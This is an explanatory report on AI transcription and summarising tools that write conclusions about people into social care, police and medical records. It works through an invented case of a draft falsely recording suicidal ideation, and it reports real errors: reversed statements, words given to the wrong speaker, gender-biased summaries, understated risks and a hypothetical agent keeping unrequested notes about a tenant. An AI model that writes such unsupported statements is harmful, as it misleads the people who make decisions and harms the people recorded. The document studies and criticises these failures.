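# AI-written conclusions about people in official records

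## What counts as an AI-written conclusion about a person

An AI-written conclusion about a person is a judgement in an official record, for instance that he is at risk or that she was aggressive, whose wording came from an AI model. It counts as AI-written whoever later put their name to it. A sentence that only reports what somebody said or did is not a conclusion in this sense. Social services, hospitals, police forces and employers consult their records about people when they decide whether to offer care, change a treatment, pursue a case or renew a contract. Until a few years ago staff wrote almost everything in these records themselves. Many now use software built on large language models, AI systems that generate text from patterns in the writing they were trained on. The software can turn a recorded conversation or a body-camera video into a case note, a medical note or a police report.

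A record is all the documents that an organisation keeps about one person and consults when it decides about them. An entry is one dated item in the record, such as a visit note or an incident report. A draft is text that a model has produced and that nobody has yet accepted into the record. A draft can become an entry when someone copies and pastes it into the record. In Dumfries and Galloway, a council area in south-west Scotland, social workers must edit every AI-generated note and then copy it into the council's case system, and from then on they own it. Stephen Morgan, the council's service director, explained this process in CELCIS's February 2026 webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

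### A constructed example

The following case is invented, but it resembles an error that a social worker described to researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society.

A social worker visits Mr Carr, who is 52 and rents a damp flat from the council. He agrees to let her record the conversation with an AI note-taking tool. In the bedroom she remarks on the black mould along the outside wall. Mr Carr says he has rung the housing office four times since January and nobody has come. Then he adds, "I can't go on like this." She asks which number he has been ringing, and they spend the rest of the visit on the repair. Neither of them mentions suicide or self-harm. Afterwards the tool writes a five-sentence draft.

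| Sentence in the draft | Kind of statement | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Visited Mr Carr at home on 3 March. | Observation | The date and content of the recording |
| 2. There is black mould on the bedroom wall. | Observation | The social worker saw it and remarked on it aloud |
| 3. Mr Carr said that he had rung the housing office four times since January and that nobody had come. | Reported statement | His words on the recording |
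| 4. Mr Carr expressed suicidal ideation. | Conclusion | "I can't go on like this" |
| 5. The condition of the flat is affecting his wellbeing. | Conclusion | The mould, the four calls and the same remark |

An observation is what someone saw or heard, or what a recording shows. A reported statement is what a named person said, recorded as that person's words, not as fact. Sentence 3 would still be accurate if the housing office's log showed only two calls, because it reports only what Mr Carr told the writer.

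A conclusion is a judgement about a person that goes beyond the observations, such as a motive, a diagnosis, a risk or a character trait. Sentence 4 is a conclusion that is easy to mistake for an observation. "Suicidal ideation" is the clinical term for thinking about or planning suicide, and the verb "expressed" makes the sentence read like a report of what Mr Carr said. A reader will naturally suppose he talked about killing himself, when in fact he talked about his housing. The sentence doesn't show that the clinical term was inferred from his words.

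Sentence 5 is also a conclusion, but an acceptable one. Social workers have to draw conclusions, and anyone who played back this recording could see why someone drew that one. Sentence 4 is an unsupported statement, which means that the source material (here, the recording) does not bear it out. An unsupported statement may still be true. People sometimes use Mr Carr's words to mean that they want to die, and he may have meant that, but the social worker didn't ask. Even if he turned out months later to have been suicidal that afternoon, the sentence would still have been unsupported when the tool produced it.

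A finding is a conclusion that an authorised person reaches through a stated procedure. A judge's ruling on disputed facts is a finding, and so is a psychiatrist's diagnosis after an examination. If a mental health clinician had seen Mr Carr, asked him directly about suicide and assessed the risk under her service's procedure, she might have written the same words as sentence 4. She could have been wrong, but there would have been a named person to question and a method to examine, and sentence 4 as drafted has neither.

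### Four kinds of tool

The tools that produce such text differ in how far their output goes beyond the source material. A transcription tool stays closest because it converts speech into written words. From the visit to Mr Carr, it would produce "I can't go on like this" with his name beside it. It can get words wrong, and Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for England's Department for Education, notes that such software can have trouble with jargon. But an accurate transcript adds no judgement about the speaker to what the people in the room said.

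Few products only transcribe. Morgan describes Magic Notes, the tool his council bought, as "a Dictaphone and a typist", and he stresses that the council does not ask it to analyse what people say. But in the same talk he says it produces a list of actions from an hour's supervision meeting. Picking out actions is not ordinarily part of a typist's job. Imogen Parker (2025) argues in *Transcribing trust* that "transcription" is increasingly a misnomer because many of these applications also summarise, write reports or support decisions, and that errors in those functions may be harder to notice than errors in a transcript.

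Summarising involves choosing what to keep and how to word it, and the wording alone can introduce a conclusion about a person. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman, Salter and colleagues, 2026) describes the digital scribes that English councils are piloting, which record an assessment meeting, transcribe it and condense it into a standard template. Draft One, a product of the American police technology company Axon, similarly turns body-camera footage into the text of a police report. A tool of this kind might condense the same remark to "Mr Carr is worn down by the state of his flat" or to "Mr Carr expressed suicidal ideation". The second version includes a conclusion about his mental state that nobody asked the tool for.

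An assessment tool is designed to produce a judgement about a person, such as a score, a category or a level of need. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that handles wills and probate, uses one on its own employees. The software assesses more than 50 aspects of each customer call and gives managers a pass or fail, according to *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), a bdnews24 article that relays reporting by the Guardian. The Co-op says the tool supports staff and makes no decisions.

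Some assessment tools go by other names. Research in Practice describes "cognitive search", which retrieves case notes by meaning rather than keyword. A social worker who searches for "instances of neglect" will get notes that describe neglectful situations, even if no author used the word. This helps someone with a thick file and little time, but it also means that the software has sorted a family under "neglect" when the person who visited them may have considered the word and decided against it. A search for clients at risk of suicide could return Mr Carr's entry even if the draft had kept his own words.

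An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, uses tools such as email or a booking system, and can write and read its own files. Suppose the council asks an agent to arrange Mr Carr's repair. To keep track of the work, the agent might save a note such as "vulnerable tenant, possible suicide risk" and use it when it next handles his case. Nobody asked for the note, and there may be no stage when someone reads it in draft. The nearest category in Research in Practice's account is automated workflows, which trigger a task or an alert with little human involvement. Those workflows follow criteria that someone set in advance, whereas an agent can write anything in its notes.

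### Who uses them

Estimates of how widely staff use these tools vary with what is counted, and some of the largest count access rather than regular use. Social work in Britain has the fullest figures. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities used the same AI transcription tool in 2025. A council can be included in such a count even if most of its staff don't regularly use the tool. Dumfries and Galloway, for example, trained 1,100 people on Magic Notes and has about 300 regular users, according to Morgan in the CELCIS webinar.

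Surveys of individuals give a rough idea of actual use. In spring 2025, researchers working for Social Work England, the profession's regulator, surveyed 155 social workers. Of these, 40% had used AI with direction from their employer and 24% had used generative AI without it (*The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*). The sample is small, but the 24% is a reason to distrust any count based on what employers have bought. Among councils already using or exploring AI, 44% had applied it in adult health and social care, 31% in children's, and 84% in corporate functions, which include human resources and meeting minutes, according to the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025). A later review of 101 council case studies, *AI in local government* (2026), lists note-taking, transcription and translation among the most common uses.

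Central government is encouraging this. In November 2026 it published its first guidance on AI across children's and adult social care in England. The guidance is non-statutory, according to the landing page of the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). In the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), ministers commend uses ranging from transcribing case notes to "identifying gaps in support", which is assessment. The appeal is clear from the pilot they cite in Swindon, where the time to write up an assessment fell from four hours to an hour and a half.

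CARE, a Christian charity that comments on public policy, reports that 98% of general practitioners (GPs) have access to AI transcription through Accurx, a digital healthcare platform, but this figure doesn't show how many use it. Parker recounts a 2025 warning from NHS England's national chief clinical information officer that many such tools were in widespread clinical use without meeting NHS rules on data protection and safety. Researchers at the University of Oxford describe evidence on the longer-term effects of AI scribes as scarce, and plan to compare notes written by GPs with notes from the scribes.

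In August 2025, Mother Jones reported that at least 21 American police departments had experimented with Draft One. Police in Fresno, California, had used it for more than 3,000 incidents in about five months, and police in South Jordan, Utah, had used it to produce more than 900 reports in about eight months, on matters from welfare checks to kidnapping. These numbers come from logs that the magazine obtained through freedom of information requests. Comparable figures are not available for every department. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had turned off the label that identifies a report as AI-written, so outsiders cannot tell which of their reports to count.

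In England and Wales the nearest equivalent is in probation. The Ministry of Justice gave its own tool, Justice Transcribe, to all probation officers in February and March 2026 and is exploring its use with the police, according to the National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities*. The ministry and the prison and probation service, which developed the tool, estimate that it will save 450,000 hours a year. The data on employment are the most limited. The Co-op's system covers dozens of staff, and the Local Government Association's 84% figure combines human resources with procurement and cyber security. None of these counts has a category for notes that AI agents write for themselves.

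### Why a wrong conclusion differs from a wrong date

AI tools also get names and dates wrong. These errors can do real harm, since a wrong name may attach one person's history to another, but a document usually shows the correct name or date. If the draft had put the visit to Mr Carr on 13 March, the social worker's diary or the time stamp on the recording would show the mistake, and correcting it would take no judgement.

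No single document does this for sentence 4. The recording does not contradict it, because nobody raised the subject of suicide, so Mr Carr never denied thinking about it, and the six words he did speak are compatible with it. A colleague who checks the recording will find a phrase that fits the conclusion and may take it as confirmation. The best evidence against the conclusion might be his manner. Perhaps he laughed and waved his phone at the social worker as he spoke. That evidence would be mostly in her memory, and Parker asks whether note-taking will come to cover only what people say aloud, leaving out body language and silences. Someone could ask Mr Carr today, but his answer would be about today, and he would probably deny having such thoughts whether he never had them or was hiding them.

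The conclusion also affects how people interpret later events. Suppose that in April Mr Carr misses an appointment, stops ringing the housing office and gives his cat to his sister. Someone who knows only about the mould will think he is sick of the phone queue and doesn't want to keep a cat in that flat. But someone who has just read sentence 4 may see a man withdrawing from help and putting his affairs in order, and may then write another entry that will seem to confirm the first. Hardly anyone would interpret these events differently because they wrongly thought the social worker came on the 13th.

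The risk of suicide is a good reason to ask Mr Carr what he meant. A false alarm is a better mistake than a missed warning, and a social worker who heard those words and gave them no thought would have done worse than the software. But filing sentence 4 makes it less likely that anyone will ask, because the next reader will assume that somebody already has.

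## How models come to write unsupported statements about people

The sentence "Mr Carr expressed suicidal ideation" would have come from software that works in stages. Speech recognition turns the recording into words, a second program assigns the words to speakers, and a language model rewrites the result, often to fit a form. Each stage works only from the previous stage's output, so if the transcript lacks a word, the language model cannot recover it from the recording, and the draft will show no gap. Some newer models take in sound and video directly, but they still have to establish who said what and can go wrong at the same points.

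### From the recording to the draft

Police tools that use only the sound from a body camera miss gestures. Sims, in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated*, describes how Draft One transcribes body-camera audio in English or Spanish and generates the narrative with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. If a man silently holds out his hands to show that they are empty, the officer has to add that to the draft herself. Code Four, a rival product that police in Heber City, Utah, are testing, also uses the video.

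Speech recognition software then matches the sounds to the words that seem to fit best. Westword (2025), a Denver newspaper, described a demonstration in which an officer in Arvada, Colorado, used Draft One to write up a mock car theft. The woman playing the victim gave her surname as Martines and spelled it out, but the draft used the more common spelling, "Martinez". She also said she had left a vape pen plugged in inside the car, which the draft called a "bank pen". The officer corrected both errors. A reader would notice that "bank pen" is odd, but would have to remember the spelling or replay the recording to know that "Martinez" is wrong.

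Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the CELCIS webinar that academic studies have found transcription tools perform worse with some accents, with speech impediments and with people whose first language isn't English. A social worker will often speak more clearly into her own device than a client who has had a stroke, so the transcript may be least accurate for the person the record is about.

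Next the software assigns each stretch of speech to a speaker, usually by grouping stretches that sound like one voice. This is harder when people interrupt, give one-word answers or stand far from the microphone. Suppose the social worker had said, "So you're not coping," and Mr Carr had answered, "With that phone queue? No." If the software assigns both lines to Mr Carr, every word in the transcript is accurate, but he appears to volunteer that he isn't coping. A language model given this transcript might write "Mr Carr said that he was not coping", which would be a fair summary of it.

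The language model receives the labelled transcript and an instruction, such as to write a case note about the visit. It writes the note a word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the instruction, the transcript and what it has written so far. Which continuations are likely depends on the text it was trained on, which will have included many notes, reports and forms. This is why the output looks like a case note, but it also means that a phrase common in such notes may be added even if nobody said anything during the visit to justify it. Unless the developer has added a separate check, nothing in this process compares the finished sentence with the recording.

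Many tools, including the digital scribes that Meers and colleagues describe, also have the model fill in a form, which may have headings for topics that the conversation didn't cover. Suppose the council's form has a field for "Risk to self". The social worker knows that she didn't ask Mr Carr about this, so if she filled in the form by hand she could write "not discussed". The model has only the heading and the transcript. In notes that people write, a statement about risk usually follows such a heading, so the model is likely to write one too, and the closest material in the transcript is "I can't go on like this".

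A developer can instruct the model to write "not discussed" when the transcript has nothing on a topic. That should help with a heading such as "Mobility", which didn't come up in the visit. It would help less with Mr Carr's remark, because the transcript contains something that looks relevant. This account of templates is an inference from how language models generate text. None of the studies described below compared drafts written with and without such a field, so the size of the effect is unknown. Many social workers have also filled in a box because the system wouldn't let them leave it empty.

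A conventional narrative can work like a template even if it has no headings. Victoria Police in Australia receive some reports of minor crime through an online form, and a contact centre worker can now press a button to turn the answers into the kind of prose officers are used to. According to iTnews' *Vic Police uses AI to reformat community-submitted crime reports*, an inspector who watched the tool on its first day said it wrote out "the story the police were expecting to see". He meant this as praise, and iTnews reports no errors. But a story usually has a sequence of events and people with intentions, and the answers on a form may include neither. If someone reports only that a bike and its lock were gone by eight o'clock, writing "the offender cut the lock and made off" adds a method that nobody witnessed. That addition would matter if the person had named a neighbour as the offender,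 though it hardly matters when the offender is unknown.

### Five faults

In its study of AI transcription in social work, the Ada Lovelace Institute collected several examples of unsupported statements that the tools can produce. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. Most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools. The rest included managers who buy or evaluate the tools and experts from industry and universities.

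The most serious example comes from an interview quoted in *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article in the British Association of Social Workers' magazine, *Professional Social Work*. A social worker said that a tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" although the client had "at no point" talked about it. The social worker removed the statement before filing the note. It isn't clear whether the tool invented the statement or based it on a remark like Mr Carr's. The difference matters for preventing similar errors, because a search of the transcript would have exposed an invention at once, but if there was such a remark, the search would have found a phrase that seemed to support the statement.

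A draft can also assign recorded words to the wrong speaker. In Heber City, a Draft One report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. Sims attributes this to a Disney film, *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. Police departments say they have adjusted Draft One to output only what is on the audio. In a sense it did so here, since the words about the frog were on the recording, but it put words from a film into an account of what the officer did. The officer who edited the report caught the error before submitting it. The mistake would have been much easier to believe if the television had been showing a crime drama in which a man shouted that he had a gun.

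Omission is harder to define because every summary leaves things out, usually with good reason. It becomes a fault when the missing information would have changed the reader's conclusion. Bruff gave the example of a document that mentioned the weather or somebody's pets when the social worker wanted it to discuss the parents' intense arguments at home, which were distressing a child. Such a note could be accurate, but a colleague who read it before the next visit would not know to ask about the arguments.

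Dropping a single word can reverse a statement. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a case that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. Draft One produced a report stating that someone with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats against (a woman's) life". An officer who reviewed the body-camera footage said the woman had told police there were "no threats or anything like that". Police found the error because they were testing the tool on a past case, so they could compare the draft with footage, and no live decision depended on it.

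The speech recognition may have missed the word "no", or the language model may have had an accurate transcript and still written the reverse. The published account doesn't establish which happened. After writing about a hidden gun and a frightened woman, a model might well assign a higher probability to a threat than to no threat, since threats are common in reports that contain both. This error is more dangerous than the one about the frog because it is a plausible statement about a person whom police already had reason to suspect, and anyone who searched the transcript for "threats" would find the word there.

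Omissions can also affect one group more than another. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used 617 descriptions of older people's needs that social workers in one London authority had written between 2010 and 2020. Rickman made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender, so Mrs Smith with dementia and reduced mobility became Mr Smith with the same conditions. Four language models then summarised both versions, so any consistent difference between the men's and women's summaries had to come from the model.

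Summaries written by Gemma, a small Google model from 2024, used words for physical health problems about 5% more often for men than for women (15,065 times against 14,391) and words for mental health about 8% more often. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". In another pair, the man's summary described him as having a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package, while the woman's, based on the same facts, described her as independent and able to maintain her personal care. Councils allocate care according to need, so the woman could receive less care because of her summary.

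Llama 3, a model that Meta released in the same year, showed no significant gender difference on any of Rickman's measures. So this bias depends on the model and is not inevitable in a summary. Both models are now old and were small for their time, and Rickman tested them on short texts from a single area, so the results don't show how the products that councils use today behave. Parker notes that councils have no detailed comparisons of those products for bias. A social worker could not easily check for it herself, because she sees only one summary of one woman. Every sentence in it may be defensible, and she would have to compare it with the summary a man would have received to see the bias.

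The sentence about Mr Carr is faulty in a different way, because it turns an ordinary remark into a clinical category. A draft can also turn a remark into a legal category, for instance by changing "he grabbed my sleeve" to "he assaulted her". The style of these tools may encourage such changes. Several of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace study found the generated text "very academic and very formal". People say they are fed up or at the end of their tether, and the formal equivalents are often terms, such as "low mood", that clinicians use with a narrower meaning. A model that only makes the language more formal can therefore add a judgement about someone's health.

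A model can also hide a risk by putting something in a familiar category. *AI is being used in social services* (Sleep, Maitra and colleagues, 2025) describes how a child protection worker in Victoria used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, to draft documents. ChatGPT referred to a doll that someone had used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy". It may have used that phrase because most texts that mention a child and a doll are about toys. The description left out the sexual use, which was the reason to record the doll at all. The state's information commissioner afterwards banned generative AI in child protection work. A council that worried only about exaggerated risks would have missed this error, because the draft understated the risk.

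The last fault is writing a complete narrative from too little information. Fortune (2025) reports on a footnote in a November 2025 opinion by Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, about the conduct of immigration agents during a crackdown in the area. The footnote concerned body-camera video of an agent who gave ChatGPT a brief sentence and several images and asked it to compile a narrative for a use-of-force report. Such a report normally has to explain what the person did, what the agent did in response and why the force was necessary. A sentence and a few images can't contain much of this, so if the model produces a complete narrative, it has to get the rest from what such narratives usually say.

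Ellis wrote that the use of ChatGPT undermined the agents' credibility and, more tentatively, that it "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". According to Gizmodo, she found the written reports often inconsistent with the footage and deemed them unreliable, but the footnote linked ChatGPT to at least one report, not to all of them. Agents can also write inaccurate accounts of their own use of force without any software. Her remarks are good evidence that someone used a chatbot in this way for a serious official document, but weak evidence about how many of the inaccuracies came from it.

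Something similar can happen in social work with less obvious carelessness. Parker reports that some social workers use the tools as an "on-the-fly" notetaker while travelling between appointments. If Mr Carr had refused to be recorded, the social worker might have sat in her car afterwards and said, "Carr, mould still there, upset about repairs, says he can't go on." A tool could turn that into five polished sentences. The recording would contain her shortened recollection of his words, so anyone who later checked the draft against it would be comparing the draft with what she remembered.

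### Why fluency is no sign of support

People reasonably take good writing as a sign that the writer knew what she was writing about. If a nurse writes "expressed suicidal ideation without plan or intent", the wording suggests that she has had clinical training and that she asked about plans and intent. A language model can produce the same phrase without having had the training or asked the questions. It generates supported and unsupported sentences in the same way, so they are equally grammatical and sound equally confident, and a reader can't tell them apart from the prose alone.

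Human notes often show where their author was unsure. A social worker might write "?low mood, ask next time", or leave a space for a name she didn't catch. The rewriting stage tends to remove such marks. It can also remove the traces of earlier errors. If the transcript has Mr Carr saying "I can't go on light this", a reader will see that something went wrong and may go back to the recording. The model will probably turn it into a clean sentence saying that he can't go on. In the Ada Lovelace interviews, social workers complained about "gibberish" in some of the output, but readers can at least notice that kind of error.

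Detail is also a poor guide to whether a statement is supported. A draft that says Mr Carr "became tearful when discussing his housing situation" sounds more like a witness's account than one that says he was upset, because a person who makes things up usually has to think of the details and risks getting caught. A model can invent a tearful moment as easily as it writes any other phrase.

### How often it happens

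The Ada Lovelace interviews show that unsupported statements turn up in real social work and that some get past the person who should have caught them, but not how often this happens. People remember the note that wrongly mentioned suicide and forget the fifty before it that were fine, which would make errors seem more common than they are. They also can't report errors they never noticed, which would have the opposite effect. Parker describes the sample as small-scale and the social workers in it as overwhelmingly enthusiastic about the tools, so their reports of errors are unlikely to come from hostility to them.

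According to Bruff, no interviewee reported AI errors in their own filed notes, but some reported seeing them in their colleagues' work. One said that notes with wrong names, or with talk about somebody's cat, had gone onto children's files. The people who agreed to an interview may have been unusually careful checkers, but it seems at least as likely that their colleagues would have reported errors in the interviewees' notes. Councils could settle some of this by counting the errors in filed notes, but Bruff said that their evaluations tend to measure time saved, and Parker says that independent, systematic evaluations of the different tools are lacking.

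Measuring the rate of unsupported statements requires running the software on a fixed set of recordings and comparing every statement in the output with the source. Mustafa and Husain (2026) did this for police video in *From Weapons to Events*. They used 27 body-worn video recordings from 16 British police forces, 118 minutes in total, which news outlets or the forces had made public. They tested four systems that take in both picture and sound. One was their own hybrid pipeline, and the other three used general models from Google, Alibaba and Nvidia.

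Each system produced a transcript, which labelled every line as spoken by an officer, a member of the public or someone else, and a list of events with start and end times. An event might be an arrest, the use of a Taser or an assault on an officer. A separate model, GPT-5, sorted the events into 16 types but could not add or remove any. Another AI model, acting as the judge, received the recording and one event at a time, and labelled each event as supported or unsupported. To check the judge, two people who could not see its answers labelled 100 of the events. The judge's answer matched the label they settled on for 96 of them.

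| System | Word error rate of the transcript | Utterances without the correct speaker | Events the recording did not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's hybrid pipeline | 5.7% | 27.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7.9% | 30.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus (Alibaba) | 12.5% | 36.2% | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni (Nvidia) | 13.7% | 47.6% | 29.5% |

In the first two columns of figures, the best system got only about one word in 18 wrong but failed to give the correct speaker for more than a quarter of the utterances. A supplier's claim that its transcripts are accurate may therefore be true of the words while the speaker labels are much less accurate. In a record about a person, the labels can matter more. Mustafa and Husain list attributing another speaker's threats to a suspect among the worst errors that such a system could put into a record.

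The 27.7% figure includes utterances that the system missed altogether, so it isn't the share of remarks attributed to the wrong person. It also counts only errors in the speaker's role, so giving one bystander's words to another would not count, although it might matter a great deal to both of them. The 13.6% figure includes events that were duplicates, uncertain or only partly supported by the recording. Of the 100 events that people checked, 25 counted as unsupported, and 15 of those had no support at all. Mustafa and Husain point out that an unsupported event may still have happened, perhaps out of the camera's view.

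Most of the recordings came from news outlets, which tend to publish violent or controversial incidents, so they are not typical of police work. Many had also been edited. The researchers scored event detection out of 100, deducting points for both missed and wrong events. Their own pipeline scored 68.3 on recordings under two minutes, 53.0 on those over five, and 49.7 on the three with mostly shouting or crowd noise. A calm conversation in Mr Carr's bedroom should be easier. But the test may also have overstated how well the systems perform, since the videos and the news coverage of them were public and could have been in the models' training data.

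Mustafa and Husain call the set a pilot and say it cannot show how reliable such systems would be in operation. They ran each system once and reported no margins of error, so the small gap between their own pipeline and Gemini is little evidence that one is better. No police force has used the pipeline, and the test did not include Draft One or any of the tools that councils buy. Nearly all the event types are things a camera can show, such as handcuffing or a car chase. The test measured how often the systems got observations wrong. It did not cover statements about motives, diagnoses or risk, which often cannot be checked against the video.

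To check whether the models had invented illnesses, Rickman searched 29,616 summaries for any of 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original text. The search found 18, or about one for every 1,600 summaries. Most of the large gap between this and the police result probably comes from the task. Rickman's models were shortening a few hundred words of tidy written English, with no speakers to tell apart and no crowd noise. The search was also narrow. It could find "dementia" in the summary of someone without dementia, but not a wrong statement that used none of the 54 terms. It would have missed the summary that called a woman independent when the same text about a man led to a list of his needs.

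Medical notes lie somewhere between these two cases. An AI scribe in a doctor's surgery starts from speech, as the police systems do, but usually in a quiet room with two people who take turns. Rickman's low figure for invented diagnoses can't simply be applied to scribes' notes, because it doesn't cover errors introduced in recording and transcription, before the summary begins. A useful error rate for clinical notes would need to include omissions and statements attributed to the wrong speaker as well as inventions, and to distinguish minor errors, such as a misspelt street, from serious ones, such as a misstated allergy. The researchers at Oxford who plan to compare scribes' notes with those that GPs write themselves will have to make the same distinctions.

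Their plan includes a comparison with people, which the other studies lack. Parker allows that the tools, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as or better than those of a stretched social worker. This is quite possible, since a social worker who writes up four visits at ten in the evening will forget things, mix up two conversations and record conclusions that her clients would dispute. Mustafa and Husain did not ask police officers to write up the same 27 recordings, so their 13.6% cannot be compared with a human figure.

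## How a filed draft comes to be read as a finding

Someone who reads a file months later usually can't re-examine the event it describes and often can't question the writer, so she has to judge a sentence partly by its surroundings, such as its date, the name under it and the documents on either side. A draft gets these within seconds of being filed, and loses most of the signs that might have warned her it was a draft.

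### From the draft to a decision

Suppose the social worker files Mr Carr's draft unchanged. She has two more visits that day, and she would rather leave in a mention of suicide than take one out. The tool displays a warning above the draft that AI wrote the text and that it may contain mistakes. She pastes only the five sentences into the council's case system, so the warning is lost. It was the draft's only hedge, and a weak one because it applied as much to the mould as to the suicidal ideation, but it did give readers a reason to be careful.

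The case system adds a date, a case number and the social worker's name to the entry, and lists it between Mr Carr's tenancy agreement and a hospital letter about his back. Two parties signed the agreement and a consultant examined Mr Carr's back, but all three items look much alike in the list. The tool deletes its recordings after 30 days, so by the middle of April the only way to check sentence 4 against what Mr Carr said is to ask the social worker what she remembers of one visit among dozens.

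On 20 March a colleague refers Mr Carr to the housing team. She wants the mould dealt with quickly, so she describes it and adds the sentence most likely to get attention, "Mr Carr expressed suicidal ideation." She leaves out the four phone calls, so a housing officer who reads the referral has no reason to connect the phrase with a man who was fed up with a phone queue. She also leaves out the first social worker's name. There are now two documents with different dates and authors, and the second author has never met Mr Carr.

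In May an officer, with or without an AI tool, prepares half a page on each tenant for a panel that allocates flats. His entry under "Risks" reads "History of suicidal ideation; recent disengagement from services". The second part comes from the appointment he missed in April. "History of" gives no date or speaker and suggests more than one occurrence, whereas "expressed" referred to something that happened on one afternoon. The line above it reads "Type 2 diabetes", which a blood test confirmed.

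The panel has a dry flat to offer on the ninth floor. One member points to the risk line, the others agree that it would be wrong to put Mr Carr up there, and the flat goes to somebody else, so he stays in his mouldy home. The minutes read "Unsuitable owing to suicide risk". The panel took the risk as given and never considered his mental state. But because an authorised body followed its procedure and reached a decision, the next reader may well take the minutes for a finding about his mental state.

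Nobody in this sequence behaved badly. The panel member would have been blamed for ignoring a recorded suicide risk if it had been real, but nobody would blame her for heeding it. The same is true of the colleague and the officer. Each of them is safer passing on a statement about danger than removing it, which is why such statements are so readily passed on. The same thing could happen to a phrase that a tired social worker had typed herself, but someone could at least have asked her what she meant by it.

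The route from draft to decision can be much shorter in criminal cases. Police reports are often the only official account of an incident, as Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, an American law review article. Prosecutors rely on them to decide what to charge, and judges rely on them to decide whether to detain someone before trial. They also influence plea bargains, in which a defendant may plead guilty without a court examining the evidence. Ferguson is most concerned about minor offences, because they get little further investigation. A prosecutor with forty shoplifting cases may have only the police report to go on in each.

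In medicine, the danger is that a later clinician will read the entry before meeting the patient. *The hidden risks of AI-generated progress notes in psychotherapy* (Lazarus, 2026) mentions a case in which an AI-generated therapy note falsely documented a history of childhood sexual abuse. Lazarus, a physician writing an opinion piece, gives no source for the case, so it is weak evidence that this happened. But such an entry would be hard for a patient to refute, because if the next therapist asked about the abuse and he denied it, she might conclude that he wasn't ready to talk about it.

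### What a date and a signature prove

Suppose the case system stamped Mr Carr's entry at 15:42 on 3 March. If the clock was right and nobody can alter the log, the text existed at that time. If Mr Carr came to harm in May, the stamp would show that nobody had added the warning afterwards to protect the council. But the system did not check the text against the recording or anything else before stamping it, and it would have given the same stamp to an entry that described him as cheerful. A stronger seal, such as a cryptographic one, would be stronger evidence that nobody had changed the text since, but the text could still have been wrong from the start.

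People have good reason to trust notes made at the time, which are usually more accurate than notes written months later because memory fades and changes. This reason doesn't apply to an AI draft, because the model works from a transcript and could have produced an equally accurate note two months later. A very early timestamp may even be a reason for doubt. If the visit ended at 15:38 and the note is stamped 15:42, the social worker had four minutes to generate the draft, read it, compare it with what she remembered and paste it in.

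The signature shows who accepted the text. Readers take it to mean that the signer vouched for every sentence, but she may not have, particularly given automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and miss its errors and omissions. The case number shows only whose file the entry is in. All of these details are accurate, and they can make a reader more confident in sentence 4 even though they add no information about what Mr Carr meant.

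### Experiments on readers

Only some of the relevant experiments used text written by an AI model. In one that did, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people in the United States 40 quiz questions each, with a language model's answers and explanations. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to judge the harder questions themselves, so they were in roughly the same position as the housing panel, with a confident text and little else to go on.

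In the first experiment, participants read the models' explanations unaltered and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Steyvers and colleagues then measured how often participants gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%, and the participants scored about 59% to 60%. The researchers also extracted the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which users don't normally see, and these scored 75% to 78%. So the software contained some useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it never reached the reader.

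The second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference the researchers did not regard as meaningful. If readers of case notes behave the same way, an extra clause about Mr Carr becoming tearful would make sentence 4 more convincing whether or not he had cried.

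Participants were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses whose wording matched the model's own probability, readers' estimates were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. So readers do pay attention to expressions of doubt, provided that the doubt varies from one statement to the next. The warning above Mr Carr's draft did not vary, so even if somebody had copied it across, it would have been less useful than a question mark beside sentence 4.

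A larger experiment, reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), had a similar result for confidence. In it, 1,364 people answered a set of ten questions and reported how confident they were. Confidence rose in the groups that saw a model's answer, especially when the model also stated its own confidence. Some of that rise may have been justified, because a second opinion from a good source is a reason to be surer. Sentence 4 gives no confidence figure, but it is a flat assertion, which a reader may also take as a sign of confidence.

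Both experiments recruited members of the public and used quiz questions, which have right answers. Neither tested judgements about a person. The first used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so readers' trust would more often be justified, but readers wouldn't be better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

Ease of reading seems to matter separately from length. In psychology experiments that mostly predate chatbots, people tended to rate a statement as more likely to be true when it was easy to read or when they had seen it before. The statements were typically short trivia claims written by people. Sentence 4 would have both advantages by June, since it is easy to read and a panel member who reads the whole file will see the claim three times.

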